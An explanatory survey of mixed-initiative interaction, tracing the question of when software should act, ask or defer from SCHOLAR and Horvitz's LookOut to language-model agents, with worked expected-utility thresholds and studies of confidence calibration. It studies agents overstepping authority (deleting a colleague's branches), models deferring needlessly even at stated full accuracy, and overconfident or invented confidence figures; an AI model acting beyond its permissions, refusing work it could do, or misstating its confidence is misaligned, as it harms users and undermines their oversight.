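# Mixed-initiative interaction and when AI agents should act or ask

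## What mixed-initiative interaction is and where the ideas come from

Mixed-initiative interaction is a way of working in which either the person or the software may take the next step, ask a question or hand over control. It lies between tools like a pocket calculator, which does nothing until someone presses a key, and devices like a thermostat, which runs for years without anyone's input. Designers of mixed-initiative systems therefore have to decide when the software should act on its own and when it should check with the person first.

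Suppose a programmer types "clean up old branches" to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and change code. A branch is a separate line of work in a shared code project, and finished ones tend to pile up. The agent finds forty branches. Thirty contain only work that is already in the main code. The other ten contain changes that exist nowhere else, and some of those branches belong to a colleague. The instruction leaves open what "old" means. If the agent deletes all forty, the colleague may lose a week's work, but if it asks about each one, it saves the programmer little effort.

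Taking the initiative means making the next move without waiting for the other side to request it. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Eric Horvitz gives the example of a flight-booking program that takes the initiative by asking which city the caller wants to fly to, and a caller who takes it by interrupting to add a side trip. Horvitz adds that the idea also applies outside conversation, to any problem that people and computers solve by interleaving their contributions.

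At any moment the agent with the forty branches has four options. It can act by deleting the branches it judges to be old. It can ask, either with a clarifying question about what the programmer wants ("does old mean merged, or untouched since spring?") or with a confirmation, which requests a yes or no to something the agent has already chosen ("delete these thirty?"). It can defer, which means handing the decision to someone better placed to make it, such as the colleague who owns the branches, or to a stronger system. Or it can do nothing. Unlike an agent that defers, one that asks keeps the job and continues once it has the answer. Postponing the job until the programmer is free is called waiting here, not deferring.

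### A tutor that took questions

The term goes back at least to Jaime Carbonell's 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*. Carbonell was reacting to the teaching software of the day, which could not answer a student's other questions because teachers had typed in every passage of text, every question and every answer they expected. Carbonell's own program, SCHOLAR, used a network of linked facts about the geography of South America both to make up questions and to answer the student's. Carbonell explained in a journal paper the same year that this allowed a dialogue "with questions and answers from both sides".

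*Natural Communication with Computers III* (Bobrow, 1970), a report on research at Bolt Beranek and Newman, includes part of a session between SCHOLAR and a student. SCHOLAR asks whether a statement about the area of Paraguay is correct. The student, who has just got the area of Brazil wrong, ignores the question and asks for the area of Brazil. SCHOLAR gives the figure, then tells the student to answer the question still open. Later, the student types a command to switch to plain question-answering, and SCHOLAR asks for a yes or no before it changes mode. Carbonell and Collins (1974) published a session in which the program gives the student a little more freedom. After dealing with a request about Peru, it lets the student choose between answering its question and asking another.

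SCHOLAR was poor at working out why a student had made a mistake. Balacheff (2012), in *Did Scholar, the TEL environment of the 70s, involve adaptivity or personnalisation?*, quotes Carbonell's remark that the system could "ask for help when complicated diagnoses appear needed", which hints at the idea of deferring. Carbonell died in 1973 and did not develop SCHOLAR much further.

SCHOLAR only talked, though, so it could not damage anything, and a badly timed question wasted only a few seconds of the student's time. The same report by Bobrow describes a tool that did change its user's work, and its design problem looks much more like the one with the branches. The tool, called "do what I mean", was a set of error-correcting features in the firm's version of the LISP programming language. In the printed example, a user defines a function for computing factorials, misspells two names and types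 a 9 instead of a closing parenthesis. When the user runs the function on the number 3, the software immediately repairs the errors and returns 6.

Bobrow lists five criteria for such tools:

- The user must be able to turn the whole feature off.
- The user must be able to interrupt or abort any correction.
- The program must have a measure of how certain it is about a mistake and its remedy, and must use that measure to set how much it interacts with the user.
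- It should tell significant corrections from trivial ones, and interact more over the significant ones.
- The user should be able to state a degree of confidence in the program's corrections, and so control how often it checks.

Anyone who has used a coding agent will recognise most of this list, but Bobrow does not specify how certain the program had to be before it could stop asking, or how to weigh that certainty against the importance of the correction.

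### Agents against direct manipulation

By the 1990s the same disagreement had reached everyday software. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated it at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from those debates.

Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, every action is quick, small and reversible, and the screen responds within about a tenth of a second. One of his examples was a display of 4,700 juvenile justice cases. Strange lines on it looked like a programming bug, but clicking on them revealed a batch of drug arrests from one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such a pattern, which people see at once. His main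 concern was responsibility. He thought that people who can see and control what the computer does can answer for the result, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged everyone to treat the computer as responsible.

Maes defined a software agent by how it differs from ordinary programs. It is tailored to one user's habits and interests, can take the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as those interests change. She argued that people needed such software because they were overloaded. The Web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, most new users had no training, and they had more and more to keep track of. People in that position delegate, as they do with a car mechanic. Kasbah, one of her group's systems, sold second-hand goods on its user's behalf. The user might tell it to offer a CD at $12, go no lower than $9, take up to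 two months, and hold out on price until near the end. The agent then negotiated on its own within those limits.

Much of the disagreement turned out to be about different kinds of work. When an audience member asked how either approach would fare in medical systems or cockpits, Maes replied that she had deliberately stayed with problems where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting an uninteresting web page, because she expected it to be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Shneiderman replied that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped them. Both answers can be true, and together they shift the question from whether agents are a good idea in general to how much harm a wrong guess would do in a particular case.

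Both speakers made concessions. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive machinery beneath the surface, as in a car engine, provided the controls stay predictable. He also called for experiments with real users doing real tasks, but neither speaker presented one that compared the two approaches. *Automation*, a textbook chapter on human–computer interaction, describes the debate as having "crystallized into mixed-initiative interfaces". That is fair for desktop software, though the term "mixed-initiative" was already 27 years old at the time of the debate.

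### Horvitz's principles

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set out to join the two camps. He thought agents had disappointed because they guessed badly at what users wanted, ignored the benefits and drawbacks of acting, picked poor moments, and gave users too few chances to steer the service or correct its results. The paper offers twelve principles and illustrates them with LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. Five of the principles deal with the value of the service, the refinement of its results, manners, memory and learning, and the other seven bear on whether to act or ask.

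Horvitz starts from uncertainty about the user's goals. A program often cannot tell what a person wants, and it can do better by estimating how likely each possibility is than by picking one and treating it as certain. In the branches example, "old" might mean merged or merely neglected. The agent should act only when it expects acting to leave the user better off than holding back. If the doubt is large enough to matter, the agent can ask the user, but Horvitz also takes into account the harm of bothering someone needlessly. That harm depends on the user's attention. A question that barely disturbs someone between two tasks may be very disruptive in the middle of a hard one, so it can be better to wait.

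The remaining principles limit the harm from bad decisions. Users should be able to start and stop the service directly and efficiently, in case the software fails to act or acts when unwanted. Designers should also minimize the effects of poor guesses. Horvitz suggests offers that are easy to dismiss and disappear after a while, and the coding agent could similarly save a copy of everything it deletes. Finally, a program that is unsure of the exact request should do less but do it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. The coding agent could delete the thirty merged branches and list the other ten.

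These last principles reduce the need to ask. If the programmer can restore a deleted branch in a second, asking for confirmation before each deletion has little benefit. Horvitz drew the twelve principles from his experience building LookOut and reports no experiment in which people did better with them than without.

### Adaptive and adaptable automation

Horvitz was writing about office software, but human factors, the study of how people work with machines, came to a similar problem through cockpits and control rooms. Its researchers have published guidelines on dividing tasks between people and machines since at least the early 1950s. *What to Automate* (2013) points out that designers of automation have typically decided this division in advance and kept it fixed. The alternative is to let the division change during the work, but then a person or machine has to decide when.

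In adaptive automation, the system decides when the automation changes. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) gives the example of phones that silence their ringers when the owner's calendar shows an appointment. For safety-critical work, a report by O'Hara and Higgins for the US nuclear regulator lists poor task performance and high operator workload as example triggers. In adaptable automation, the person decides. With cruise control, for example, the driver hands over the car's speed and takes it back at will. The standard example in the research literature is the aircraft autopilot, whose level of control the pilot can adjust at any time.

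Later writers, including Feigh and colleagues, usually credit the distinction between adaptive and adaptable systems to the German researcher Reinhard Oppermann. In *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*, Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk trace their definitions to the introduction of a 1994 book that Oppermann edited. *What to Automate* cites the same introduction for adaptable automation, together with a 2001 work by the human factors researcher Mark Scerbo. So Oppermann established the pair of terms for software that adjusts to its users, and Scerbo and other human factors researchers applied them to automation. It would be too strong to say that Oppermann coined the terms, because researchers were already writing about "adaptive aiding" in 1988, and the full title of his 1994 book, *Adaptive user support*, includes the phrase "manually and automatically adaptable software", which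 uses "adaptable" for both kinds. Usage is still loose in places. Feigh and colleagues, for example, explain the distinction but then apply their own classification to both kinds.

The two terms name the ends of a scale. Oppermann and colleagues mark five points on it:

1. The system changes itself and the user has no control.
2. The system changes itself but tells the user beforehand.
3. The system suggests changes and the user selects among them.
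4. The user decides on a change and the system carries it out.
5. The user starts the change and the system initiates nothing.

At the third point, the software asks. On their account, a system's place on the scale should depend on its purpose. They favour user control in office software, because the program is a tool for the user's own purposes. They favour adaptive systems for teaching, partly because students often misjudge what they have understood and partly because a student may finish with a program before learning how to adjust it. Apart from saving effort, then, one reason to give the machine initiative is that it may judge some matters better than the user.

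### Agents, tool calls and permissions

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Each action it requests is a tool call. For the branches, one tool call might list them all, another might look up who last changed each one, and another might delete one. The model only requests the action, and the software around it carries it out, so a person can step in between. With a permission prompt, the software shows the user the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. Feigh and colleagues describe a similar, older arrangement in aviation called "management by permission", in which the automation carries out a task only once the person allows it.

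Prompting the user for every tool call would be tedious, so agents come with permission modes, which are settings that fix which kinds of action the agent may take without asking. One mode might let the agent read any file but prompt before every change, while a looser one might allow edits and prompt only for deletions. Since the user picks the mode and can change it, it is a form of adaptable automation.

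A permission prompt always asks the user to confirm an action the agent has already chosen, so a programmer who had different branches in mind can only refuse and explain. The model asks a clarifying question only if it detects that the request is unclear and judges the doubt worth raising. A stricter permission mode therefore produces more prompts, but the agent may still never ask which branches count as "old".

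## The expected-utility rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

The principle that software should act only when acting leaves the user better off doesn't specify how sure the software must be. Horvitz derived the required certainty with a short calculation, which his scheduling assistant, LookOut, applied to the messages its user opened.

### What LookOut did

LookOut ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Someone who read "lunch on Thursday?" in an email had to find the calendar button, look up the day, enter the times and type a subject to schedule it. LookOut could do all of this after one click or none.

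It first read the header, subject and body of the message on the screen and estimated the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule something. If that probability was high enough, or the user agreed to an offer, it searched the text for a date and time. It counted from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today, and it recognised phrases such as "grab lunch". It then opened the calendar, filled in an appointment and left the user to correct and save it.

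LookOut used a text classifier to estimate p(G|E), the probability of a goal G (the user wants to schedule) given the evidence E (the text of the message). The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature of a text. Horvitz first trained it on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that did not. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved that message as a new positive training example.

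G meant that the user would want the service for this particular message. An email with the minutes of last week's meeting, for example, can be full of dates without its reader wanting to schedule anything. Horvitz gives no figures for how often the classifier was right, or for whether users scheduled something in about 70% of the cases it rated at 70%. The calculation that follows depends on the classifier's probabilities matching these actual rates.

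LookOut used the probability to choose whether to do nothing and leave the user to work by hand, ask whether the user wanted the calendar or an appointment, or go ahead without asking. In its most elaborate mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and recognized answers such as "yeah", "do it" and "go away". The character waited longer for an answer when the classifier's probability was higher, and if none came, it made an apologetic gesture and vanished.

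### Deriving the threshold

Without the option to ask, LookOut can only act or not act. The user either wants the action or does not, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from zero to one for how good it is for the user.

| | User wants it (G) | User does not want it (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts (A) | u(A,G) | u(A,¬G) |
| Software does not act (¬A) | u(¬A,G) | u(¬A,¬G) |

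Write p for p(G|E). The expected utility of an option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

eu(A) = p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,¬G)

eu(¬A) = p · u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A,¬G)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

eu(A) − eu(¬A) = p · [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] − (1 − p) · [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The first bracket is the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, and the second is the harm of acting when the user does not. Acting is better whenever p times the benefit exceeds (1 − p) times the harm. The two sides are equal at the action threshold, which Horvitz calls p*:

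p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

The threshold is the harm divided by the sum of harm and benefit. If harm and benefit are equal, the software should act when it is more than 50% sure. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the software should act only when it is more than 90% sure.

For example, suppose that when LookOut makes an appointment the user wanted, the outcome is worth 1, and that doing nothing when the user wanted nothing is also worth 1. An unwanted appointment popping up over the email is worth 0. Having to make a wanted appointment by hand is worth 0.3, since the user still gets the appointment but with some effort. The harm is then 1 − 0 = 1 and the benefit is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so p* = 1/1.7, or about 0.59.

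The utilities can change from one minute to the next. In Horvitz's example, an unwanted window bothers a user more when they are deep in another task, which raises the threshold. A large screen makes the same window less of a nuisance, which lowers the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more by having to do the work by hand, and if this reduces u(¬A,G) from 0.3 to 0, p* drops from 0.59 to 0.5.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer had already done this calculation for medicine, working out the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited*, a later paper on their method, sets out the same four utilities, with "the patient has the disease" in place of "the user wants the action".

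### Adding a question

Asking adds two outcomes. The software may ask a user who wants the action, with utility u(D,G), or one who does not, with utility u(D,¬G). (D is for dialogue.) Asking someone who wants the action is usually a little worse than just doing it, because the user has to answer. Asking someone who does not want it is usually much better than doing it anyway. The expected utility follows the same pattern as before:

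eu(D) = p · u(D,G) + (1 − p) · u(D,¬G)

The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against p, the probability that the user wants the action, and the best option at any p is the one with the highest line. The line for doing nothing starts high and falls as p increases, while the line for acting starts low and rises. The line for asking is usually nearly flat and can lie above both in the middle. In that case there are two thresholds, and the best choice is to do nothing below the lower one, ask between them, and act above the higher one.

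Suppose a question bothers the user only slightly, so that u(D,G) = 0.85 and u(D,¬G) = 0.8. With the earlier numbers, doing nothing has an expected utility of 1 − 0.7p, asking has 0.8 + 0.05p, and acting has p. Doing nothing and asking have equal expected utility when 0.2 = 0.75p, or p ≈ 0.27. Asking and acting have equal expected utility when 0.8 = 0.95p, or p ≈ 0.84. LookOut should do nothing below 0.27, ask between 0.27 and 0.84, and act above 0.84.

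The action threshold has gone up from 0.59 to 0.84, although acting is no riskier than before. At p = 0.7, acting is worth 0.70, doing nothing 0.51 and asking 0.835, so LookOut should ask if it can and otherwise act.

If the unwanted action does serious damage, such as deleting a colleague's unmerged branches, u(A,¬G) might be −4. (This is outside Horvitz's zero-to-one scale, but adding 4 to every utility and dividing by 5 restores the scale without changing either threshold.) Acting is then worth 5p − 4, which is better than asking only when p is above 0.97. The lower threshold stays at 0.27 because it depends only on the utilities of asking and doing nothing. If the agent keeps a copy of everything it deletes, u(A,¬G) rises towards 0 and the upper threshold falls back towards 0.84.

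Asking can also interrupt the user so much that it is never the best choice. If u(D,G) = 0.6 and u(D,¬G) = 0.5, asking is worth 0.5 + 0.1p. At p = 0.59, where the lines for acting and doing nothing cross, both are worth 0.59 and asking is worth 0.56. At any other p, asking is even further below the better of the two, so there is again a single threshold of 0.59.

| Case | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
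|---|---|---|---|
| No question possible | below 0.59 | – | above 0.59 |
| Cheap question | below 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.84 | above 0.84 |
| Cheap question, unwanted action costs −4 | below 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.97 | above 0.97 |
| Costly question | below 0.59 | never | above 0.59 |

The method also works with more than three options. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that offer help unprompted. If each option's expected utility is a straight line in p, the best choice can change only where two lines cross. If the options can also be ordered so that each line's slope is at least as large as the one before, a higher p never moves the best choice to an earlier option. LookOut might open the calendar at the right week without creating an appointment. If that is worth 0.9 to a user who wants an appointment and 0.6 to one who does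 not, it is the best option when p is between 0.80 and 0.86. Asking is best just below that range, and acting is best above it.

Tang and colleagues also warn against using one fixed threshold on the probability that the user needs help, because the best response at a given probability can change if the suggestion is poor or the action is risky. A coding agent may be 90% sure that its user wants a merged branch deleted and equally sure about an unmerged one. With the numbers above, it should delete the merged branch and ask about the unmerged one.

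### Who set the numbers

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them with their own, and the program then recalculated the thresholds. Users who did not want to assign utilities to outcomes such as an unwanted pop-up could directly set the thresholds for asking and acting.

Horvitz points out that a threshold set by hand still implies something about utilities. If a user tells LookOut to act without asking only above a probability of 0.9, this implies that the harm of creating an unwanted appointment instead of asking is nine times the benefit of creating a wanted one without asking. People may find a threshold easier to choose than utilities would be, but choosing one also sets this ratio, even if they haven't thought about it.

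Users could also run LookOut in a manual mode, in which it acted only when they clicked its icon. They could have it put a red check mark on the icon whenever it would have stepped in under an automatic mode, and hovering there showed what it would have done. This let them judge its guesses before allowing it to act on them.

In human factors terms, LookOut was adaptive within adaptable limits. For each message, the program decided whether to act, ask or do nothing, using criteria the user had set.

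### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Horvitz's group had already built a control like this for Lumière, a research project that began in 1993 and aimed to work out from software users' actions what help they needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the group first tested whether people could do this. Users worked on tasks in Excel, believing that an experimental help system was monitoring them. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who watched a copy of the screen and typed their suggestions.

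The experts could often recognise what a user was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice was harmful. Users took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right, and gave more advice based on the same wrong guess. With practice, they gave less advice and began to phrase it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

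The Lumière prototype for Excel estimated the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment, from signs such as searching through several menus and then pausing. If the probability passed a threshold the user had set, a small window appeared with a suggestion. The window did not interrupt typing, and it disappeared with a short apology if the user ignored it. Each window had a "volume control", a slider that users could move towards "bother me less" or "bother me more".

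In January 1997 Microsoft shipped a descendant of Lumière as the Office Assistant in Office 97. Its default character was the animated paperclip later known as Clippy. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the product kept no lasting profile of the user, did not estimate the user's skill, and used only the most recent few events. It also did not use the likelihood that the user needed help, or the expected utility of helping, to decide when to appear. It used the Lumière method only when users asked for help.

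Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project*, his own account of the work, that the Office team used a fairly simple set of rules, rather than the researchers' approach, to make the paperclip appear with tips. The researchers had worried that this would distract users, and had hoped that later versions would adopt their approach and their windows that users did not have to dismiss. In May 1997, Horvitz was already playing down how much intelligent work that version of the Assistant could do (Salon, 1997).

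Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, gives a different account in the Clippy chapter of his memoir *Hardcore Software*. He agrees that choosing when Clippy should appear was the hardest part, but says the artificial intelligence approach "proved inadequate at the time" because the products had too many commands and too many possible moments to step in. He also objects to a later interview in which the researcher behind the method blamed the failure on Office using too little of it. Sinofsky considers Clippy as much the researchers' work as the product team's.

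Sinofsky singles out one mistake, the Assistant's offer to help write a letter. The offer appeared when someone typed "Dear", a name and a return in Word, and accepting it opened a complicated series of forms. The probability that such a person is writing a letter is close to 1, but the rule uses the probability that they want help with it, which might be 0.1. With the example utilities, doing nothing is then worth 0.93 and a question that barely disturbs the user 0.81, so the Assistant should have done nothing. LookOut's classifier was correctly trained to predict whether the user wanted the calendar.

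Whichever account of the reason is right, the Office Assistant did not use expected utility to decide when to appear, so its failure is little evidence about how well the rule works. Office did not ship a version that followed the rule, so we don't know whether people would have liked it better. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in 2001 (Fortune, 2016).

### The rule applied to language models

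LookOut computed its thresholds in ordinary code and used the classifier only to estimate the probability. A language-model agent usually makes the whole decision in one step, so it is unclear whether it follows anything like the rule without help.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested this with a simpler decision, between acting and deferring to a person. Acting costs nothing if the model is right and c_w if it is wrong, while deferring always costs c_l, the person's time. If p is the probability that the model is right, acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) · c_w < c_l, which means p must be above 1 − c_l/c_w. For example, if a mistake costs four times as much as the person's time, the model should act when it is more than 75% sure. Horvitz's 1999 rule does not include deferring, though Horvitz and Tim Paek later wrote about when a telephone system should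 pass a caller to a human receptionist.

One study tested eight language models on real cases in which people had made or recorded a decision, such as loan applications and comments that might be toxic. Each case came with a statement of how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that kind, so the models did not have to guess the accuracy. All eight deferred less as the stated accuracy went up, but the accuracy at which they went from mostly deferring to mostly acting varied widely. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B the estimate was above 100%, so the fitted line had them deferring more often than not even at 100% accuracy.

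The baseline prompts did not mention costs, so no one threshold was correct. In a further test, the prompt said that a wrong answer cost four times as much as deferring. With little room to reason, GPT-5-mini then made the lower-cost choice in 75.8% of cases, up from 64.7%, while Qwen3.5-9B rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. When they could also reason more, they reached 87.1% and 78.8%. After training on worked examples that calculated the expected cost step by step, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice almost every time, even on a kind of decision that was not in its training. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the trained model made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. The eight models are not among today's strongest, and stronger ones may do better. A builder who wants a particular threshold should measure it, since even two models from one family were 38 points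 apart.

The other approach is to take the arithmetic out of the model again, as LookOut did. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, did this for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The language model answers questions about an instruction, a calibration step turns the answers into probabilities that it is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and a fixed rule picks the response with the lowest expected loss. The operator sets the losses:

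| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the instruction is either clear or unsafe, and let p be the probability that it is clear. The expected cost is 20(1 − p) for executing and p + 2(1 − p) for asking, so executing is better only when 18(1 − p) < p, which means p > 18/19, or about 0.95. If the instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the threshold is 5/6. Derner's thresholds come from the same algebra as Horvitz's, and Derner cites the 1999 paper among the classical sources.

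On household instructions, the gate's average loss was 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included a prompt that simply gave the model the loss values. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In settings it had not been fitted to, its loss was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons, but never significantly higher. The tests used three small models deciding on text, without a robot moving, and each decision took eleven model outputs instead of the one a direct prompt needs.

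Derner's tests also show that a strict threshold can make an agent useless if its probability estimates are too coarse. One version estimated the probability only from a vote among ten sampled answers. In two of the six model configurations, it never executed a clear instruction, because even a unanimous vote gave a probability too low to pass the threshold.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule considers one decision at a time. LookOut's choice to do nothing about a message does not end the matter, since the user may do something a minute later that makes the goal obvious. Tang and colleagues therefore count the chance to act later as part of the value of staying silent. If waiting costs so little that u(¬A,G) is 0.8 and not 0.3, the first threshold in the worked example rises from 0.59 to 0.83. (LookOut handled timing separately, by delaying its offers according to the length of the message.)

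Mistakes also have effects that outlast the decision. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) took 30 participants through scenarios with an agent that helped unasked. When the agent once went further than participants wanted, their trust fell sharply, even though the work itself was correct, and it did not always recover when the agent returned to the behaviour they preferred. Participants were judging scenarios, so the size of the effect in real use is uncertain. But a user who loses trust may switch an agent off and lose everything it would have done later. A designer with some idea of the size of this loss can lower u(A,¬G) to account for it.

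The rule's second assumption is that someone knows the utilities. Derner describes the numbers in the loss table as a statement of preference, not an estimate. That is reasonable when the person who bears the loss chooses the numbers, but a wrong number can lead the agent to a much worse choice. Suppose a designer sets the utility of an unwanted deletion at 0 when it is really −4. At p = 0.9 the agent will act, for an expected utility of 0.5, when asking would have given 0.845. The rule also counts only the user's utility, so the loss to a colleague whose branches disappear counts only as far as the user cares about it.

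The rule also assumes that answers are trustworthy. In the worked example, the values for asking, 0.85 and 0.8, hold only if a user who does not want the action says no. Pauker and Kassirer dealt with the same problem in medicine, where a doctor can order a test before treating but the test is sometimes wrong. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that the formula includes the test's error rates, and that the range of probabilities in which testing is worthwhile depends on them.

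Suppose an unwanted action has a utility of −4, and users who do not want the action approve it anyway one time in five, out of habit. Asking such a user then has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) − 0.2 = −0.2, where the last term is the bother of the question, compared with 0.8 if they always refused. The threshold for acting without asking hardly moves, from 0.97 to 0.96, but the threshold for asking at all rises from 0.27 to 0.69. Below 0.69, the agent does better to do nothing than to propose an action the user may approve out of habit. Derner's loss table makes a similar allowance by assigning a loss of 2 to asking about an unsafe instruction, because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out.

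G is about what the user wants, not what the user has the authority to order. The programmer may well want the colleague's branches gone without having the authority to order their deletion. Derner's gate counts an instruction from someone not entitled to give it as unsafe and assigns a loss of 20 to executing it. But any finite loss gives a threshold below 1. Even with a loss of 100, the gate would execute once it was more than 99% sure that the instruction was clear. Tang and colleagues object to treating a lack of permission as a loss because a large enough benefit could outweigh it. In their model, the agent removes every action for which it has no verified permission before comparing expected utilities. Asking for permission can remain an option.

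## How an agent judges whether it has understood the request

The expected-utility rule depends on p, the probability that the user wants the action. LookOut got p from a classifier trained on about a thousand emails to recognize one goal. A language-model agent takes requests about almost anything, and nobody can train a classifier for every possible goal, so developers usually try to get p from the language model itself.

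An agent's confidence score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, as the expected-utility rule requires. It discriminates if it tends to be higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a review of 120 papers, point out that a score can be calibrated without discriminating. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports can't help anyone choose which cases to ask about.

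The usual measure of discrimination is the ROC-AUC. If you pick one case at random where the agent was right and one where it was wrong, the ROC-AUC is the probability that the agent was more confident in the first. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

### Three ways to get a probability

The simplest way is to tell the model to write its confidence next to each action. This takes almost no extra computation and works with any model that returns text. But the model generates the number the same way as the rest of its text, and Lin and colleagues warn that the number may not reflect whatever produced the answer. Stated confidence also tends to be high and round, and it changes with the wording of the prompt.

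Errors in an agent's stated confidence can be large. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, compared GPT-5.1's stated confidence with its success rate in five simulated environments, using three prompts. Confidence was too high in all fifteen combinations, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. In the earlier example where asking has little downside, LookOut should ask whenever p is between 0.27 and 0.84. If it were right 60% of the time but reported 90% confidence, it would never ask, even though it should.

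Stated confidence can still be useful if it ranks cases correctly, but the evidence that it does so in long tasks is also weak. Lin and colleagues ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

Another way is to read the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. For an action that is L tokens long, a common measure of uncertainty is

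U = −(1/L) · Σ log p(token i | everything before it)

U is zero if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens become less predictable. Dividing by L keeps long commands from scoring as more uncertain just because they are long. Some commercial services don't provide token probabilities, though many companies that host open models do.

Token probabilities measure how predictable the exact wording was, which can differ from how sure the model is of the meaning. Suppose a model asked to delete old branches is 80% sure that it should delete the merged ones, but two differently worded commands would do this equally well. If it splits evenly between them, each command has a probability of only 40%. Token probabilities can also overstate the model's certainty, which is more dangerous. Once the model has decided in its reasoning that "old" means merged, the command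 that follows is easy to predict, so its tokens get high probabilities even if that reading was a guess.

The remaining way is to run the model several times on the same request and see how often the answers agree. If six of ten runs take "old" to mean merged and four take it to mean untouched since spring, the request is probably unclear, even if every run went ahead without expressing doubt. Researchers usually group the answers by meaning before they measure the spread, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Grouping actions is harder because two differently worded database queries may return the same result, and the same query may return different results an hour apart. Sampling also multiplies the compute by the number of runs, and it misses mistakes that the model makes every time. If all ten runs take "old" to mean merged, they agree even when the programmer meant something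 else.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) compared the last two methods on 2,411 steps that a mid-sized model, Qwen3-80B, took in a simulated household. GPT-5.2 judged whether each step was right or wrong, because the environment does not. Three measures based on the token probabilities of the action had an ROC-AUC between 0.68 and 0.71, while three based on repeated sampling scored between 0.55 and 0.58. Even the best measure ranked a right step and a wrong step in the wrong order about three times in ten.

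### Doubt about the request and doubt about the work

All these numbers combine doubt about what the user wants with doubt about how to provide it. Matsnev gives the example of a shopping agent that reports low confidence. If the request is precise but the shop has many similar products, the agent should carry on carefully. If the user typed "find me a shirt" without a colour or size, it should ask.

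In the branch example, the right remedy depends on what the agent doesn't know. If it doesn't know whether a branch is merged, it can run a command to find out. If it can't follow a branch's tangled changes, a stronger model may help. Asking the programmer about those changes would try their patience and might not help, since people often don't remember such things. But if the agent doesn't know what "old" means, only the programmer can tell it. Lin and colleagues similarly match an unclear request with a question, missing knowledge with a search or a handover, and an unreliable tool with a second check. Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, also separate what the user wants from what the model predicts when an agent fills in the details of a tool call.

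An older division in statistics separates aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise that nobody can remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which more information would reduce. It fits this problem badly, because the agent can't remove the doubt about "old" by rereading the request but can remove it by asking one question. Matsnev cites Kirchhof and colleagues, who argue that whether such a doubt counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the point of view.

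Matsnev's remedy is to have the model give two ratings at every step. It first rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (exactly one correct reading) through 0.5 (the user probably has an unstated preference) to 1 (critical details are missing). It then chooses an action and rates its confidence that the action will help. If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification, however confident it is in the action.

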